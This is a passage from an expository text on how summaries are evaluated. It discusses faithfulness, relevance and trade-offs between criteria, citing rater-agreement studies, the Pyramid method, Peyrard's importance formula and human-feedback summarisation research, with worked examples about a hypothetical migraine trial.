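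The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's, and 19 of Claude 2's. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the count to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 93 for LLaMA 3.3. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by three models as in summaries that experts wrote for a medical digest.

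Because this method counts grammatical forms, it also catches changes that many raters would accept. For example, Peters and Chin-Yee list a summary in which bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers, where the abstract had "was associated".

Whether a change of tense matters depends partly on the reader. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people how widely scientific conclusions apply, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Psychologists read statements like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" 0.3 points more narrowly than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers read them 0.5 points more narrowly. A rater judging faithfulness compares the summary's wording with the source's, so the difference between how they read each tense matters more than how narrowly they read either one. Switching from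 the present to the past tense narrowed the psychologists' reading by half a point more than the laypeople's. Psychologists should therefore be more likely to object when a summary changes "reduced" to "reduces", though the study didn't ask anyone to judge summaries.

A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Someone could summarise the migraine trial by writing that one in ten people on the drug had dizzy spells and that people on the drug still had migraines. The report supports both claims, but a reader would conclude that the drug doesn't work. A rater who checks one claim at a time can't detect this. Under OpenAI's scale, a rater who noticed what was missing would mark the summary down for its misleading implication. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether the fault is unfaithfulness or poor coverage.

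A garbled sentence may not make any claim. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) reports a pilot study in which raters often disagreed about sentences such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday." One rater might call this unfaithful because no team can beat itself. Another might mentally correct the second name and accept the rest, and a third might find no claim to check.

### Getting raters to agree

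Durmus and colleagues dealt with garbled sentences by splitting the task into steps. Raters first decided whether a sentence was meaningful or nonsensical, without considering the article. If it was meaningful, they noted any minor grammatical problems. Only sentences that at least four of five raters found meaningful could go on to the faithfulness question. Raters who called a sentence unfaithful then said whether the article lacked its information or contradicted it.

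The first step should now remove "Chelsea beat Chelsea", but raters still disagreed about the remaining sentences. On XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that mostly use new wording, an average of 81% to 92% of raters sided with the majority on whether a sentence made sense, but only 70% to 72% did on whether it was faithful.

Even 70% is less agreement than it sounds, because random answers could produce it. For one of the models, about 40% of the votes were "faithful". If five raters judged each sentence, as in the first step, and each answered "faithful" at random 40% of the time, an average of 70% would still side with the majority. The decision tree removed one source of confusion, but it didn't settle how far a paraphrase can depart from its source.

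Krishna and colleagues tried smaller units. Of 44 papers in which people evaluated long summaries, they found that 37 had raters judge the whole summary at once. They compared this with asking for a yes-or-no judgement on each clause, using the same 120 summaries for both methods. The clause-by-clause score is

$$F = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} F_c$$

where $C$ is the set of clauses in the summary, $|C|$ is their number, and $F_c$ is 1 if the rater finds clause $c$ faithful and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. A lower number means that the scores were closer together.

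| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories (SQuALITY) | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed) | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with the models blocked from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Some of this improvement may come from averaging over clauses. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each rater marks each one faithful at random, with probability 0.8. The standard deviation of the raters' scores is then $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 20} \approx 0.09$, or 9 points, even though they have no shared view about which clauses are wrong. A small spread in the averages therefore doesn't show that raters object to the same clauses. For the stories, the two methods also used different groups of raters.

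The clause method still helps with comparing models, because its scores vary less and so give narrower margins of error. Raters can also save time by checking only half the clauses, since the resulting scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the misleading summary of the migraine trial would score 100%, and because every clause counts equally, a wrong date lowers the score as much as a wrong drug.

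Bao and colleagues gave questionable and benign cases their own labels, separate from "consistent" and "unwanted". Eleven annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, judged 660 summaries written by ten models. These were hard cases, because the researchers had picked sources whose summaries often divided automatic detectors. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted" alone. It was 0.68 when benign cases counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category.

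The annotators reached these figures only after discussing their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha could be as low as 0. Bao and colleagues attribute this partly to oversights, since even experienced annotators miss hallucinations. Discussion can correct oversights, but agreement on questionable and benign cases stayed low even afterward.

Which model looks most faithful also depends on which labels are counted. If only unwanted hallucinations count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten models, with 49% of its summaries affected. If questionable and benign ones count too, the figure rises to 84% and it ties for seventh. The best automatic detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 58% on these summaries, where chance is 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 72% on the same benchmark for a newer method, FaithJudge,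 running on a small open model.

### Checking against the source or the world

Liu and colleagues asked whether language models now summarise as well as people do. Between March and May 2026 they tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi-K2.5. All five developers have since released newer models.

For each of 1,820 sources from five datasets, three raters read six unlabelled summaries, one by a person and five by the models. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality. The human summaries' win rates against individual models ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4's and Claude's on coherence.

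The same five models also judged the summaries, and the researchers excluded each model's verdicts on its own. The models favoured the human summaries slightly more than the raters did, with win rates of 0.70 to 0.95. To check whether the models had benefited from seeing the human summaries in training, the researchers had people write 120 new ones. With these, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. Asking the models to list the main claims first, or to correct a draft, reduced the human lead on faithfulness only a little.

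In earlier studies, people often preferred model summaries to human ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because overall judgements reward fluent writing and hide gaps in content. Their own results don't fit this explanation well, because their raters' overall rankings favoured the human summaries, with win rates of 0.66 to 0.90. Perhaps the raters gave content more weight because they had just scored informativeness and faithfulness separately. Having a second group only rank the summaries could test this.

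The raters agreed well about faithfulness, with alphas of 0.72 to 0.78, but the researchers had selected them for agreement. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test of how closely their scores matched those of experts, and the researchers later excluded raters who diverged too far from the others. The guidelines also didn't clearly separate faithfulness from factual accuracy. To rate faithfulness, raters had to judge whether every claim was "factually accurate", and the guidelines allowed the outside references that would justify "Joe" Biden.

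To see how much outside knowledge matters, Liu and colleagues ran four automatic fact-checkers, which break a summary into individual claims and search for evidence for each one. When the checkers could use the source and the web, human summaries scored highest on all five datasets. The table shows the average share of claims the checkers found supported when they could use only the source.

| Dataset | Material | Human summaries | Average of five models |
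|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| SciNews | Research papers, retold as news | 0.689 | 0.741 |
| DiverseSumm | Several news articles on one event | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| VISTA | Recorded research talks | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| EurLexSum | EU laws in 24 languages | 0.850 | 0.787 |

On SciNews, the human summaries fell from first place to last. They are news articles about research, and their writers explain background that the paper leaves out. A check against the paper alone treats a correct explanation of what a protein does like an invented result. Liu and colleagues conclude that the low score mainly reflects useful context, since it recovers once the checkers can search the web. That is plausible, but the news articles are online, so the checkers could find the article they are checking, or a copy of it, and treat it as evidence.

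What counts as faithful depends partly on the summary's purpose. To understand the finding, a newspaper reader may need background that the paper leaves out. A scientist deciding whether to cite the paper needs to know which claims it supports, so adding a statement the paper doesn't support can be a fault even if the statement is true.

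## Relevance: which parts of the source matter?

A faithful summary can still be useless. The migraine report supports the sentence "Researchers tested a drug for twelve weeks", but that sentence tells a patient nothing they could use. A good summary must also be relevant. Researchers usually explain relevance as containing the important information in the source, but this is incomplete because what is important depends on who the reader is, what they need the information for, and what they already know.

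The patient needs to know about the dizzy spells. The investor may have already read the company's press release about the fall in attacks and want to know what it left out. The regulator needs details that the other two don't, such as how the researchers counted attacks and how many people dropped out. One report can contain all of this, but a short summary has to omit most of it.

### What the summary is for

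The computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, called the general-purpose summary an "ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. Even a summary that keeps the source's own emphasis assumes its readers know about as much as the people the source was written for. That may be true for the abstract of a research paper, but it isn't for a patient reading a summary of a trial report written for researchers.

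She describes a summary's purpose by its situation, audience and use. The situation is how much the writer knows about who will read the summary and when. The audience is the kind of reader, including their knowledge and interests. Possible uses include replacing the source, helping someone decide whether to read it, and refreshing the memory of someone who has read it. Her main example is a service that sends public librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. The service doesn't know exactly when or how each librarian will use a summary, the librarians vary widely, and many can't easily get the full review. She concludes that these summaries should cover the whole review and convey the reviewer's attitude to the book.

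The OpenAI researchers judged a summary by what it conveys to someone who can read only the summary. In Spärck Jones's terms, they specified the summary's use but not its audience. A reader who wants to advise the nervous 20-year-old might need to know about his three years in a relationship, while one browsing for entertainment might prefer the half-hour bike ride to the beach.

Language models prioritize some information even when they aren't told what a summary is for. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined this by checking which questions a reader could answer from models' summaries of different lengths. For clinical trials, the models discussed the study design and the statistical significance of the results mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often a type of information appears in such texts did not by itself predict its priority.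 A regulator who needs the study design and statistical significance would probably not find them in a 50-word summary.

### How much people disagree

In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held the Document Understanding Conference, a contest for summarising systems. Its assessors wrote their own summaries of news articles. For each sentence they had written, they marked whether a system's summary expressed all, most, some, hardly any or none of that sentence's content.

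Most systems copied sentences from the articles, so an assessor often met the same sentence in several summaries. Lin and Hovy (2002), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, found that conflicting scores for identical sentences affected 18% of the judgements on summaries of single articles and 7.6% of those on summaries of several articles. Matching is hard in one of their examples because a system wrote "Thousands of people are feared dead", while the assessor's summary put the number killed in an earthquake at 3,000 to perhaps 5,000. It is unclear how much of the assessor's statement the system's sentence expresses.

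These conflicts concern whether two sentences match. Lin and Hovy's other result bears more directly on importance. When a second person summarised the same article, their summary expressed only about 40% of the content of the assessor's, and only about 29% for sets of articles. The writers had chosen different things to include. The low scores can't mean that they were bad at summarising, because no system did as well.

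Disagreement is also large when summaries are very short. Kolluru and Gotoh (2005), in *On the Subjectivity of Human Authored Short Summaries*, asked four people to summarise 51 broadcast news stories in about 100 characters each. Each writer set questions that their own summary answered, and a judge then tried to answer them from the other writers' summaries. The judge found no answer to 35% of the questions. For a story about why people fall in love, one writer named the researcher, another named the brain chemical dopamine, and a third wrote only that culture and chemistry both play a role.

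Some of this is due to limited space. The longest summaries, from writers who averaged 113 and 131 characters, answered the most questions, and those from the writer who averaged 81 answered the fewest. Two people could rank the facts in the same order and still not answer each other's questions because one wrote less.

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, tested whether stating what a summary should contain would make people agree more about which parts of an article matter. They took 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and had five people summarise each one and highlight the sentences they had used. In one condition, people covered whatever they considered most important. In the other, their summaries had to answer three questions that other workers had written about the article. The table gives the average number of sentences per article that people highlighted,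 where the average article had 16.6 sentences.

| Highlighted by | No questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person | 5.41 | 4.52 |
| At least two | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| At least three | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| At least four | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| All five | 0.03 | 0.25 |

All five people chose the same sentence about three times in 100 articles without questions, and 25 times with them. We can calculate from the table that if one person highlighted a sentence, the chance that another given person did too was about 23% without questions and 45% with them. Picking sentences at random would give about 10% and 11%. People therefore share some sense of what matters in a news story before anyone gives them a purpose. Part of this agreement may arise because journalists put the main points first. In a separate test by the same researchers, almost 60% of the sentences people marked as important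 were in the first third of the article.

Even when given questions, people chose different sentences more often than not, but counting sentences exaggerates their disagreement. For example, an article about the illuminated letters from Yankee Stadium, which failed to sell at auction, gives the day of the auction as "Wednesday" in two sentences. Two people answering the question about when the auction took place could highlight different sentences and write the same answer. Kryściński and colleagues print two summaries of this article written with questions, and both report the failed sale, the owner and the years the letters were in place. Of the two written without questions, one mentions baseball memorabilia from another team and the other mentions the auction house's minimum estimate.

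The experiment shows that people agree more when they know what to look for. But the people who wrote the questions had already decided what was important, so the experiment doesn't show that people agree more about importance.

### A formula for importance

Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, defines importance mathematically and includes the reader in the definition. He divides information into "semantic units", the smallest pieces of meaning, and describes each text by the share it gives to each unit. For unit $\omega_i$, this share is $P_S(\omega_i)$ in the summary $S$ and $P_D(\omega_i)$ in the source $D$. A third share, $P_K(\omega_i)$, represents the reader's background knowledge $K$ and is high for units the reader knows well.

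Peyrard builds his definition from three quantities. Redundancy depends on the summary alone:

$$\text{Red}(S) = H_{\max} - H(S), \qquad H(S) = -\sum_i P_S(\omega_i)\log P_S(\omega_i)$$

$H(S)$ is the entropy of the summary. It reaches its maximum, $H_{\max}$, when the summary gives every unit equal space, so such a summary has no redundancy. A summary that keeps repeating a single point has the most redundancy.

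Relevance, which Peyrard uses in a narrower sense than usual, compares the summary with the source:

$$\text{Rel}(S,D) = \sum_i P_S(\omega_i)\log P_D(\omega_i)$$

Relevance is the cross-entropy between the summary's mix of topics and the source's, with its sign reversed. Cross-entropy measures how surprised someone would be, on average, if they expected the source's mix and got the summary's. Relevance is therefore high when the summary keeps to what the source mostly discusses. Alone, it would favour a summary that only repeated the source's main topic, so the definition also needs a term for redundancy.

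Informativeness compares the summary with what the reader knows:

$$\text{Inf}(S,K) = -\sum_i P_S(\omega_i)\log P_K(\omega_i)$$

Here surprise is good. The more a summary concentrates on what the reader doesn't know, the more informative it is. The overall score combines all three, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\theta(S,D,K) = -\text{Red}(S) + \alpha\,\text{Rel}(S,D) + \beta\,\text{Inf}(S,K)$$

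The best possible summary gives each unit a share proportional to its importance,

$$P^*(\omega_i) = \frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{d_i^{\alpha}}{k_i^{\beta}}$$

where $d_i$ and $k_i$ are short for $P_D(\omega_i)$ and $P_K(\omega_i)$, and $C$ makes the shares add up to 1. A unit is important if the source says a lot about it and the reader knows little about it. Up to a constant, $\theta$ is the KL divergence of the summary from these ideal shares, with its sign reversed.

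Peyrard derives this form from four requirements. Importance must rise with $d_i$, fall with $k_i$ and sum to 1, and its logarithm must be a weighted sum of the logarithms of $d_i$ and $k_i$. Without the logarithm requirement, other forms would also qualify, such as $d_i$ multiplied by $1-k_i$ and rescaled to sum to 1. He adopts that requirement so that amounts of information add up as they do in Claude Shannon's information theory, not because of anything he observed about readers.

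Suppose the migraine report gives half its space to the drug's effect, a quarter to side effects and a quarter to how the researchers ran the trial. The patient knows equally little about all three topics, so each $k_i$ is 1/3. The investor knows the effect from the press release, so $k$ is 0.8 for the effect and 0.1 for each of the other topics. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the ideal summary for the patient has the same proportions as the report. For the investor, the ratios $d_i/k_i$ are 0.625, 2.5 and 2.5, so the ideal summary gives 11% of its space to the effect and 44% to each of the other topics.

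We can then score two summaries. The balanced one covers the topics in the same proportions as the report. The other gives 20% of its space to the effect and 40% to each of the other topics. The scores use base-2 logarithms, so they are in bits, and they omit the constant $H_{\max}$.

| | Balanced summary | Side effects and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, $H(S)$ | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| Relevance | −1.50 | −1.80 |
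| Informativeness for the patient | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Informativeness for the investor | 1.82 | 2.72 |
| Total for the patient | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| Total for the investor | 1.82 | 2.44 |

The balanced summary is better for the patient and the other is better for the investor. Once someone supplies the topics, the shares and the weights, the formula ranks any two summaries for any reader. If the ideal shares are nearly even, many different summaries score almost equally well, so the choice between them matters little.

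The ranking depends heavily on numbers that someone has to choose. If $\beta$ falls below about 0.31, so that new information counts for less, the balanced summary becomes better for the investor too. The theory gives no reason to prefer $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 0.3$. The investor's 0.8 is also a guess about what someone remembers from a press release.

Readers may also want to hear about things they already know. Suppose the patient drives a lorry and her doctor has already warned her that the drug can cause dizziness. The formula gives this risk less space because she knows about it, although it is the topic she cares about most. Peyrard suggests handling interests by setting $k_i$ low for whatever a reader wants to hear about. That gives the desired result, but $K$ then represents what the designers think her summary should contain instead of what she knows.

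Peyrard tested the formula on summaries from two later contests, using single words as the units and setting both weights to 1. In one task, systems summarised ten news articles. In the other, they summarised ten more for a reader who had seen the first ten, which Peyrard used as $K$. He compared the scores with human assessments of content using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On the first task, the formula reached 0.294 and relevance alone reached 0.212. A $\tau$ of 0.294 means that, ignoring ties, the formula and the assessors ordered about 65% of pairs the same way.

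On the second task, the formula reached 0.211 and relevance alone 0.192. A scoring rule from 1969, based on features such as word frequency and a sentence's position, reached 0.205. The formula's lead was therefore small on the only task with a realistic model of what the reader knew. Peyrard acknowledges that words are a crude stand-in for units of meaning, so a better choice of unit might improve the formula's score. He also proposes fitting $K$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to human judgements. That could make the formula predict those judgements better, but the judgements would then define importance.

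### Counting what people include

Another approach is to have several people summarise the same source and see what content their summaries share. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) describes one version, called the Pyramid method. Annotators identify content units in the summaries, each no longer than a clause, whose wording may differ from one summary to another. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In four summaries of articles about the Lockerbie bombing, the accusation against two Libyans appears in all four, so its weight is 4. The year of their indictment appears in three, so its weight is 3. Usually a few units have high weights and many have low ones, which gives the method its name.

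To score a new summary, annotators add up the weights of its units and divide by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach:

$$P = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,D_i}{\text{Max}}$$

$D_i$ is the number of units of weight $i$ in the new summary, and $n$ is the number of human summaries. Units that no human summary contains count as zero. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best four-unit summary contains both units of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, for a total of 14. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one of weight 1 totals 11 and scores $11/14 \approx 0.79$.

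There are six ways to choose two units out of four, so six different summaries would get the full score. Nenkova and Passonneau start from the observation that people write equally good summaries with different content, and the method's main attraction is that its scores allow for this. The annotation is also fairly reliable. When the two researchers separately annotated the same summaries, their agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha.

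The method needs several human summaries, because a few writers may not be typical. One summary about a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a pyramid from three writers and 0.52 against one from nine. It left out facts such as the airline's failed rescue talks with Cathay Pacific, which carried little weight in the three-writer pyramid but a lot in the nine-writer one. Nenkova and Passonneau conclude that a pyramid needs at least five summaries for stable scores. Additional summaries also keep adding new content. Four 100-word summaries together contained 34 to 40 different units, and ten contained about 60.

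A simpler method drops the weights. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, break a single reference summary into "atomic content units", each stating one fact. Raters then mark whether each fact is present in the summary under test. The score is the share of facts they find,

$$f(s,A) = \frac{|A_s|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of facts from the reference and $A_s$ is the subset that summary $s$ contains. The researchers spent about 150 hours writing the units themselves and hired raters, who had to pass a test, to do the matching. The resulting collection, RoSE, covers about 22,000 summaries of news articles and chat conversations.

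The raters agreed well, with an alpha of 0.75 both for single facts and for whole summaries. Two earlier collections reached 0.66 and 0.49. When raters instead saw no reference and scored from 1 to 5 how well a summary covered the article's important content, alpha was only 0.22.

### Who chose the reference summaries

The raters who reached an agreement of 0.75 answered a different question from those who reached 0.22. They judged whether a summary mentioned a fact, not whether the fact mattered, which the writer of the reference had already decided. They could therefore have agreed this often while disagreeing completely about importance, so the higher figure doesn't show that smaller units made importance measurable.

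An example from Liu, Fabbri and colleagues shows how relying on a reference summary can affect a score. It concerns a football match in which the Arsenal goalkeeper collided with the Chelsea player Oscar. The reference yields nine facts, including that Chelsea got no penalty, that the goalkeeper clashed with Oscar, that he "clattered" Oscar, and that he is a goalkeeper. One system's summary contains seven of these facts and another's contains three. Both also report that Oscar may have had concussion, but this doesn't raise their scores because the reference omits it. A reader worried about head injuries in football would probably consider it the most important fact. The collision counts twice, and the goalkeeper's position counts as much as the missing penalty.

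Part of the gain in agreement comes from the small units. Raters who scored how well a whole summary matched a reference reached an alpha of only 0.27, so supplying a reference isn't enough to make people agree. Breaking the reference into facts makes matching more reliable, which solves the problem Lin and Hovy's assessors had with the earthquake deaths, but it doesn't help anyone decide which facts a summary should include.

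Liu, Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that importance can be subjective and that a reference may not be the true standard. They argue that differences in how people word the units don't bias comparisons, because every summary is scored against the same list. That is reasonable for the wording of the units, but it doesn't extend to the choice of reference. If the reference for the migraine trial omits the dizziness, every summary that mentions it has fewer words left for the facts that earn credit. This is a practical problem for CNN/Daily Mail, one of RoSE's datasets, where the OpenAI researchers found highlights that missed a key point of the article.

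This objection applies less to the Pyramid method, which measures how widely writers agree instead of trusting one of them. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) state in *The Pyramid Method* that the weights assume equally capable writers. The writers must also have had the right reader in mind. In summaries of the migraine trial, the dizziness might get weight 5 from five patients but only 1 from five investors. Adding more investors would make the weights more stable but no more suitable for the patient. Combining the two groups would give the dizziness a weight of 6 out of 10, which depends on how many patients and investors the researchers happened to ask.

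In her later review of the field, also titled *Automatic summarising*, Spärck Jones (2007) calls the instruction to mark important content "unavoidably vague". She accepts that reference summaries can reflect a purpose, but only if their writers had that purpose and there is evidence that the summaries serve it. Often nobody knows what existing summaries were for. She also doubts that the remedy is to make people agree through stricter instructions, since people write different summaries even when the instructions are very tight.

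Moving the judgement into the references is still useful if the designers do it deliberately. Someone has to decide what matters, and one decision by a known group of patients is easier to check than thousands by raters who each imagine a different reader. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators should specify what they want from a summary, for example with a question it has to answer. The agreement figure then shows whether raters can tell if a summary meets the specification, but not whether the specification suits the reader.

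Spärck Jones's preferred test compares what people do after reading a summary with what they would do after reading the source, so nobody has to list the important content. For the librarians, it would compare the books they buy after reading the summaries with those they would buy after reading the full reviews. For the migraine trial, researchers could give some patients the report and others a summary, and see whether the two groups make similar decisions about the drug. If leaving out the dizziness changed those decisions, the dizziness was important content. Such tests are expensive, and they may not separate good summaries from mediocre ones when the task is easy. Spärck Jones notes that very different summaries worked equally well for deciding which search results were on topic. A summary that passed the test with patients would also need a new test before it went to the regulator.

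## Overall quality: trading one criterion against another

Raters can agree on the accuracy, completeness and brevity of each summary of the migraine trial and still disagree about which is best, because their scores don't determine how much coverage a reader should give up for a shorter text.

The table combines one set of scores, from 1 to 7, in two ways. Each overall score is a weighted average, with the weights listed in the order accuracy, coverage, brevity.

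| Summary | Accuracy | Coverage | Brevity | Overall, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Overall, weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one accurate sentence | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| B: complete, a full page | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| C: fluent but overstated | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

A reader with the first set of weights prefers B, by 5.7 to 5.6, while a reader with the second prefers A, by 6.0 to 5.0. Both accept the same scores for each criterion, so their disagreement comes from the weights and not from a misreading.

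A and B are equally accurate, so the weight on accuracy doesn't affect the choice between them. B is three points ahead on coverage and four behind on brevity, so it wins only if

$$3\,w_{\text{coverage}} > 4\,w_{\text{brevity}}$$

Coverage has to count for over a third more than brevity. The patient may well give it that much weight, but the investor with fifty trials to get through may not.

The weights matter much less for ranking C. A is at least as good as C on every criterion, so C can never beat A. C beats B only if brevity counts for more than accuracy and coverage combined. If no reasonable reader of medical summaries cares that much about brevity, A and B both beat C under every reasonable weighting, and only the choice between A and B remains open.

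A weighted average is only one way to combine scores. A designer who judged each summary by its lowest score would choose A, while one who compared accuracy first and used coverage only to break ties would choose B. The average also treats every step on a scale as equal. If the raters had given B's full page a 2 for brevity instead of a 3, A would win under the first set of weights too.

### Why honest raters struggle

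Ziegler and colleagues described this problem in 2019, after asking raters to pick the best of four summaries. A rater may know whether each summary is accurate, grammatical, free of repetition and complete. But often all four have some fault, and the rater has to decide which fault matters least. The researchers themselves found it hard to make this choice consistently.

It was also hard to tell which raters were careless, since a careless choice can look like an unusual but sincere trade-off. The researchers routinely labelled their models' outputs themselves to check progress, but they were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the results. The one exception was a count of accurate summaries, which involves no trade-off.

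"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" concludes that collecting more labels and averaging them would not remove all the practical difficulties. It suggests giving raters a less ambiguous task where possible, such as describing what is wrong with a summary.

Their short written instructions defined a good summary as one that accurately states the important points, makes sense on its own, and is "useful and a good summary in general", though the last criterion is circular. They defined a bad summary as one that includes information that isn't in the text. The researchers also supplied about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves, so raters had to infer much of the standard from examples.

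With four options, two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater 38%. (The paper's main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and raters, apparently from the wrong row of its table.) Since raters agreed with each other more often than with researchers, they may have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', but the margins of error, 2 points for the raters and 5 for the mixed pairs, are too wide to be sure.

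### A standard taught by example

For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues wrote fuller instructions. They asked raters to consider six dimensions, in this order:

1. Essence: whether the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: whether it is easy to read and expresses ideas clearly.
3. Accuracy: whether it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: whether it serves the same purpose as the post.
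5. Concision: whether it is short and to the point.
6. Style: whether it is written in the style of the post.

The researchers told raters that dimensions nearer the top generally matter more, but that there are no "hard and fast rules" for trading them off. Raters would learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback.

Ranking the criteria by importance narrows the choice of weights but doesn't settle it. Suppose everyone agrees that accuracy matters most in the migraine summaries, then coverage, then brevity. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fit that order and give B the higher score, but weights of 0.4, 0.32 and 0.28 also fit it and put A ahead by 5.64 to 5.48.

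The researchers also had raters score some summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For the overall score, raters judged how well the summary represented the post and could consider any other qualities they felt were important. They did not calculate it from the other three scores. For news articles, the researchers told them to care less about how smoothly the sentences read and whether the summary matched the article's intent. The right trade-off therefore depended on the material, and the researchers never gave raters numerical weights for the criteria.

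In one comparison, raters had to choose between two summaries of a text in which a woman says she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will cry in the shop and offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. The other says only that she thinks she will "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second.

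Stiennon and colleagues chose this example to show that accuracy and coverage can conflict. They call the first summary inaccurate because the woman never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. They call the second entirely accurate but say it misses the essence of the post. Its accuracy is debatable too, because it says she thinks she will cry, while in the post she doesn't know whether she will.

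The paper also calls the trade-off between length and coverage an "arbitrary decision". This decision affected the main result, since differences in length explain about a third of the gap between the larger feedback-trained model and the imitation model of the same size. A reader who values brevity more than the raters did would see a smaller improvement.

Because the instructions could not settle such cases, the researchers trained raters to make the same choices they would. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early raters, and then wrote the instructions. New raters practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10% to 20% of each rater's work came from a shared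 pool, which let the researchers find disagreements and show them to the raters. They also ran a chat room and office hours, held occasional video calls, and fired the weakest performers.

This procedure can set a target that nobody has defined. Without a definition that a stranger could apply, the only way to find out which summary is better is to ask the researchers or someone they have trained. People can apply a learned standard to cases that no one foresaw when writing the rules, but outsiders cannot check whether a particular choice follows it, and the standard can shift while the written rules stay the same. To guard against such drift, the researchers kept asking raters to compare the imitation model's summaries with the original TL;DRs. The share preferring each stayed roughly constant, though it would also have done so if two changes in taste had cancelled out.

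### What the agreement rates compare

The study contains many agreement rates, and they are easy to confuse because they compare different people on different pairs. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Who is compared | Pairs of summaries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rater with researcher | Both from the smaller imitation model | 77% (±2) |
| Researcher with researcher | Both from the smaller imitation model | 73% (±4) |
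| Rater with rater | The reward model's training data | 72% |
| One rater with researcher | Training pairs that several raters judged | 72% |
| Majority of three raters with researcher | Training pairs that several raters judged | 77% |
| Researcher with researcher | Hardest: both from one feedback-trained model | About 65% |
| Researcher with researcher | Easiest: imitation model against the original TL;DR | About 80% |
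| Researcher with researcher | Pairs they had discussed | About 95% |

When Stiennon and colleagues compared raters with researchers, they left out pairs on which either person had no preference. The agreement rates therefore exclude some of the pairs that were hardest to decide.

In the first two rows, raters appear to have agreed with the researchers more than the researchers agreed with one another. This 4-point gap could easily be chance, given margins of 2 and 4 points. It could also be real, because raters who learned from several researchers may have picked up something like their average view, which would tend to agree with each researcher better than two researchers agree with each other.

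The training seems to have worked. If we rescale agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, agreement between researchers and raters rose from 0.17 in the 2019 study to 0.54 in the 2020 study. Agreement among the researchers barely changed, going from 0.48 to 0.46. The comparison is rough, because the models and the number of options also changed.

The three-rater vote could be taken as evidence that a right answer exists and individual raters sometimes miss it, and the observed rates fit that explanation. If each person picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people agree on about 72% of pairs and a majority of three is right on 92%. That majority agrees with a single researcher with probability $0.92 \times 0.83 + 0.08 \times 0.17 \approx 0.78$, close to the observed 77%.

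But we would see the same rates if neither summary were better and 83% of people simply liked one of them more. Voting brings the label closer to the majority's choice, whether the minority are making mistakes or have different priorities.

### Agreement after discussion

Discussion increased agreement far more than voting did. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Stiennon and colleagues don't say whether these were the same pairs, so the 30-point difference may overstate the effect of discussion.

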